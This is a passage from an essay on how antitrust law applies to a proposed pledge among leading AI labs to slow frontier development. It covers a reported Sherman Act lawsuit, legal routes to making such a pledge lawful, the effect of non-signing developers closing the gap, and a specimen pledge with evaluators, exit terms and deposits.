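A reciprocal pledge is closest to the formal promise. Features such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties would make it work, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to labs because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the industry. But a lab's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

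Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The alleged harm is to paid subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

The complaint contains no internal documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and other executives' responses as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one, and the next day its policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

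The case may well fail, since saying that everyone should slow down is different from agreeing to do it. But it suggests that labs can't avoid antitrust law just by making conditional offers in public. Reischmann and Oechssler's rule turns a set of matching offers into obligations, which would be much closer to the agreement the plaintiffs allege.

### How a pledge could become lawful

An informal government request would probably not protect the labs from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court said that officials' tacit approval would not have given oil companies immunity for fixing prices.

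Official guidance would help more. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead suggests that the agencies explain when a pause would qualify for the rule of reason. The labs could also describe a specific pledge to the Justice Department and ask it to state in a "business review letter" whether it would sue. Such a letter would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing.

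Many antitrust experts would prefer guidance to an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of them for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether agreements to slow AI needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that antitrust agencies had the authority or expertise to weigh safety against competition, which is a problem for any guidance that relied on safety benefits. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That may be true of sharing test methods, but a joint limit on the speed of AI development is much riskier legally.

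A law requiring labs to slow down would solve most of the problem. Felstead points out that companies obeying a legal requirement are not conspiring, though he sees no sign that Congress will pass such a law soon. US law generally protects companies that lobby together for legislation, even legislation that would reduce competition. The labs would therefore face less legal risk in jointly asking Congress for a mandatory waiting period than in promising each other to observe one.

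EU law allows for such agreements more explicitly. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including limits on technical development. It exempts those that promote technical or economic progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary and substantial competition remains. In 1999, the European Commission used this exemption to approve an agreement in which washing machine manufacturers stopped making their least energy-efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefits. Labs could argue that a pause has similar benefits, but they would find it harder to show how much it improved safety.

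### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Critics suspect that the labs want less competition more than they want safety. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, says companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration appears to take a similar view (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse" (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*). Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but says the proposals would all benefit Anthropic, which he says is currently winning the race.

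The charge that safety commitments favor large labs is strongest against rules that apply to everyone. A team of evaluators costing $20 million a year would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a lab with sales of $20 billion, but 20 percent at one with sales of $100 million. A pledge that binds only its signers helps newcomers instead, because it slows the leaders while others continue at full speed.

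In the pacing equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader goes only a chosen distance beyond the safe level and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. The leader's restraint therefore helps its rival.

A pledge could still protect the leading labs from competition with one another. If one lab is three months ahead of another and both accept the same delays, the gap remains, and both face less pressure to improve their products or cut prices. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Keeping that advantage makes it easier for labs to agree, but it also worries antitrust officials. The pledge should leave labs free to compete on prices, hiring and existing products, and should not restrict anyone who hasn't signed.

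### Labs that do not join

The more a pledge benefits newcomers, the sooner they catch up. Felstead quotes Anthropic's warning that a slowdown could "leave everyone less safe" if the least cautious developers caught up. Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause include participation by well-resourced labs in several countries.

Some labs that don't join make open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which the developer can't recall. How long a pledge could hold without these labs depends on how far they are behind the signers. We can assume a gap of either three or seven months, though neither figure is measured.

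If outsiders keep their current speed and the signers slow to a fraction f of that speed, the outsiders close a gap of L months in L/(1 − f) months.

| Signers' speed relative to outsiders | Time until a 3-month gap closes | Time until a 7-month gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (a pause) | 3 months | 7 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 14 months |
| 75% | 12 months | 28 months |
| 90% | 30 months | 70 months |

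A gentler slowdown lasts longer, but the total delay is no greater. At 75 percent speed, the signers make nine months' progress in the 12 months outsiders need to close a three-month gap, so they lose three months, the same as if they had paused until outsiders caught up. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If the gap is seven months or less, the leading labs can't gain that much by themselves without letting outsiders overtake them.

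The calculation may be too pessimistic. The leading labs have unreleased models, so their lead may be longer than the gap between public models. Outsiders also learn from the leaders' published methods and models, so they might slow down when the leaders do. But outsiders can cause harm without catching up. With a three-month gap, they will reach today's frontier in about three months whatever the signers do, so a pledge can only delay dangers from models more capable than today's.

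Governments could extend the delay by bringing other countries in or by restricting outsiders' access to chips and customers, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade. Amodei has proposed three kinds of international agreement, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He considers a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI the most feasible, an agreement to test models before release more difficult, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still.

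### What an exit clause does

Labs are unlikely to promise to keep waiting after a lab that hasn't signed overtakes them, so the pledge needs an exit clause. But the clause weakens the pledge, because signers can estimate when the pledge will end, and the prospect of future cooperation then gives them less reason to comply. A deposit that signers forfeit if they cheat would still deter cheating near the end.

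The choice of who decides that an outsider has caught up matters as much as how close the outsider has to be. If each lab decides for itself, a lab that wants to leave can pick whichever benchmark makes the outsider look strongest. Evaluators should decide instead, using tests the labs agreed on in advance, and their decision should release all signers on the same day so that none gets a head start.

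The exit can also be gradual. The clause could reduce a 60-day wait to a fixed minimum, then restore the full wait if the outsider fell behind again or joined. OpenAI's permission to adjust has no provision for restoring the original terms.

### A specimen pledge

The table sets out one possible pledge. It has a participation threshold but no contribution threshold, because nobody knows how much total effort would be enough.

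| Term | Specimen | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with other developers free to join | Small groups should find it easier to coordinate, but the experimental evidence is weak. The choice of labs is a guess. |
| Quantity | A 60-day wait before using a new frontier model, or any checkpoint of it, for research on its successors | Theory favours limiting speed. The figure of 60 days is a guess. |
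| Minimum | Each lab waits 14 days whatever the others do | The theory of conditional offers supports keeping a smaller offer in place. Only Anthropic has announced such a wait. |
| Participation threshold | All three named labs | In theory, this stops any of the three from free riding on the other two, but it gives each a veto. |
| Start date | 30 days after the third signature, once a law permits the agreement | The delayed start works like a refund. The legal condition follows from the antitrust risk. |
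| Checks | One evaluation team with access to every training run and usage log at all three labs, which publishes dates and breaches | Models favour fast detection in most cases. Nobody has tested whether evaluators would catch a determined cheat. |
| Exit | The wait falls to 14 days for everyone if evaluators find that an outsider is within one month of the signers' best public model | Releasing everyone together removes the head start. The one-month limit is a guess. |
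| Penalty | Each lab loses a deposit if an independent panel confirms a breach | Theory supports deposits. The right amount is unknown. |

The deposit has to be large enough that a lab would expect to lose more than it gained by cheating. If using a model 60 days early were worth $1 billion to a lab and evaluators had an 80 percent chance of catching it, the deposit would have to exceed $1.25 billion. Forfeited money should go to independent safety research, because rivals that stood to receive it would have a reason to make false accusations.

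We can also estimate how long the full 60-day wait would apply. Suppose each lab trains a new model every three months, and the wait delays it by only one month because it can keep working with older models. The signers would then make three months' progress every four months, which is 75 percent of their previous speed. If the best outsider started three months behind, it would be within one month of the signers after eight months, and the wait would fall to 14 days. By then the pledge would have delayed the frontier by two months. If the outsider started seven months behind, the full wait would apply for two years and delay the frontier by six months.

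Even six months is a modest gain for an agreement that might need an act of Congress. But the pledge would also give the labs inspectors they all trusted and some experience of keeping their word to one another. Other developers could join it too. In Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment, second pledges were more reliable than first ones, so the labs could try the pledge on one model each, then decide whether 60 days was too long or too short.
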